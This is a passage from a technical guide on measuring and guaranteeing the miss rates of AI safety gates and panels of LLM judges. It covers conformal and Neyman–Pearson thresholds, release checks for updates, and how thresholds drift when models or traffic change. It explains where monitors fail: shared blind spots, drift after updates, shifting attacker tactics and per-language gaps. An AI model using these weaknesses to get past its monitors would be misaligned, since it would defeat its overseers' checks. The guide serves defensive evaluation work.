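The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the gate catches all of 30 violations, that shows only that its miss rate is probably below about 10%. A bound of 5% requires 59 violations, all caught, and a bound of 1% requires 299. If the gate misses one violation, a bound of 1% requires 473.

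Here n is the number of violations, not the number of answers. At a base rate of 1%, an operator would have to label about 30,000 random answers to find 300 violations. Writing test violations takes less work, but the bound then applies only to violations like the ones written. Violations collected from the gate's flags can't show what it misses, because the gate caught all of them.

The same formula applies to an audit of passed answers. If the 2,000 answers in the example had contained no violations, up to about 0.15% of all passed answers, or 148, could still have been missed violations.

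### Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate

An operator may want to limit the miss rate and minimise false alarms within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach with the two errors swapped, since the earlier version limited false alarms. The obvious method, choosing a threshold that meets the limit on a labelled sample, can fail. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried it on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%, and the true error rate exceeded the limit about half the time.

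Their solution is to leave a margin for chance. The operator sets aside n violations that nobody used to train the judge and ranks them by the danger score the judge gives them. If a threshold misses k of them, the probability that its true miss rate is above the limit α is at most

Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

The operator then uses the largest k that keeps this probability below a chosen level, such as 5%.

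*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method. For misses, it requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most α, which in effect adds one imaginary miss to the sample. The table compares the methods for 300 violations and a limit of 5%.

| Method | Misses allowed in the sample | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Match the limit on the sample | 15 | None |
| Conformal risk control | 14 | The miss rate is at most 5% on average over many samples |
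| Neyman–Pearson | 8 | There is at most a 5% chance that the miss rate is above 5% |

The average guarantee is much weaker for an operator who sets a threshold once and then uses it for months. With 14 misses allowed, the chance that this threshold has a true miss rate above 5% can be about 46%. But the conformal method needs less data. It can work with 99 violations for a 1% limit on the miss rate, while the Neyman–Pearson method needs 299.

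Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, offer both kinds of guarantee for monitors that check a model's output as it appears. They recommend the stronger one when a single violation would do serious harm and there is enough data. On mathematics problems, where a wrong solution counted as unsafe, their monitors kept the miss rate within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

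An operator can apply either method to a voting rule by treating the number of flags as a danger score, but no method can improve what the judges themselves detect. With three independent judges, the any-flag rule would miss about 2 of 300 violations, which meets the 5% limit. With the shared blind spot, it would miss about 30, or 10%. The operator could then meet the limit only by blocking everything or adding a judge without that blind spot.

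Both guarantees assume that future violations resemble those in the sample. The conformal method requires the items to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and the Neyman–Pearson method requires independent items from a single source. Attackers who change tactics break both assumptions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested thresholds for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. When the model's usual error rate was above the target, a threshold set on one dataset failed on another in 14 of 16 cases.

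The original conformal method also requires that the error not rise as the gate becomes stricter. Misses meet this condition if the operator changes a single threshold or the number of flags required. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to several settings at once, which could include a separate threshold for each judge.

Like an overall false-alarm rate, an overall guarantee can hide differences between groups. If a tenth of violations are in Farsi, a gate could miss 40% of those and about 1% of the rest and still meet the 5% limit. To protect Farsi speakers, the operator needs a separate sample of violations in Farsi.

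### Checking an update before release

Changing the chatbot can introduce new violations even if its average safety score improves. If an update fixes 20 failures on a test set and causes 12 new ones, the total falls by eight, but the 12 may include the most serious failures. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) proposes a release check for public-interest systems that compares the old and new versions on a fixed set of safety tests. The check returns a decision to release, block or escalate the update, and records which judge supplied the labels and how sensitive the result is to the statistical test.

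Han and colleagues applied the check to ten pairs of models with each of 12 judge policies in turn. Depending on the pair, between 0 and 11 of the 12 policies led to a block. Part of that range must reflect real differences between the updates. But if 11 policies lead to a block and one leads to a release, an operator who relies on a single judge could reach either decision. The choice of statistical test mattered much less, since alternative tests agreed with the default in 95 of 96 comparisons.

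Five people also labelled 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed closely (a Fleiss kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their labels showed that some judge policies were stable but uninformative. For example, a judge that passed every answer would give the same result however often the operator repeated the test, but would never detect a worse model. Repeating a test therefore can't show that its judge works, so an operator should check the judge against known violations before using it to approve an update.

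### When the threshold stops meaning what it did

Updating a judge can shift its scores, so a threshold set before the update may no longer give the same error rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, an update to a Mistral model cut recall from 74% to 37%.

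AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, hardly changed. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same when every score shifts. An operator therefore has to measure misses and false alarms at the threshold in use. Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold to flag 1% of them. This needs no new labels, but an operator still needs labelled violations to check recall.

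If even one judge on a panel changes, the operator may need a different voting rule. Suppose one judge's false-alarm rate in the running example rises from 5% to 15%. False alarms per 10,000 answers then rise from 1,412 to about 2,305 under the any-flag rule, and from 72 to about 166 under majority rule.

The operator may not know that a judge has changed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from 13 developers and hosting companies. None of it let an outsider fully trace the model a company was serving back to the one it had evaluated. An operator that rents its judges should therefore regularly run the same labelled answers through them, and repeat the comparison of voting rules if the votes change.

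Traffic can change too. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that a gate's block rate won't reveal a new kind of violation that it passes. Their method uses a classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. In simulations, it detected all ten new categories they introduced, but the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the time of the alarm. A rarer danger could go unnoticed for much longer, so the method doesn't replace random audits.

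Regular checks on AI judges seem to be uncommon. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies that used AI judges in healthcare. None tested whether the judges' verdicts stayed stable over time, and 13 used no human experts to validate them.

### Whose judgement counts as the truth?

All these methods need someone to label which answers are violations. Labelling errors matter most in an audit of passed answers, where real violations are rare. Suppose reviewers of the 2,000 passed answers in the earlier example wrongly label 0.5% of the safe ones as violations. They would report about 10 false misses along with the three real ones, and the estimated recall would fall from 85% to about 58%. A second person should therefore read each apparent miss, along with some of the answers the first person accepted,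 without knowing the first labels.

Other disagreements are about the standard itself, as with the two clinicians who labelled Afrasyab's medical responses. Sandoval and Topcu count a verdict as wrong if it conflicts with the deployer's written policy. This gives labellers a definite standard, but it lets the deployer decide what counts as a miss. If a charity's policy allows a chatbot to tell political refugees to contact their embassy, the charity's records won't count that advice as a miss when the gate passes it. The operator should therefore publish the policy as well as the cost ratio.

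A single clause in a policy can affect how many violations a classifier misses. Sandoval and Topcu's policy treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers not trained on this clause had recall about 12 percentage points lower for it than for the rules they had learned.

Using an AI model to apply the policy saves labour, but the model may apply its own standard instead, as the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often did. Li, Akhtar and colleagues add that a judge and a chatbot with the same gaps in their knowledge can both miss an error and so agree. Human labels have limits too. In one medical benchmark they cite, clinicians agreed with each other slightly less (0.43) than with a panel of AI judges (0.47).

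An operator doesn't always have to settle such disagreements before choosing a rule. In Afrasyab's sample, adjusted to a base rate of 1%, the any-flag rule's break-even ratio was about 23 with one clinician's labels and about 64 with the other's. Only an operator whose ratio lies between those figures has to decide which clinician's standard to use.

If the labels do affect the choice, the operator can settle them as it would a split verdict, with an approved reviewer for the subject and a record of the dissent. Sometimes a small experiment helps more than another expert. The judges disagreed about the winter fuel answer because one expected readers to stop after the first line. The operator could show the answer to 50 pensioners who have other income and ask whether they think they would have to repay the money.
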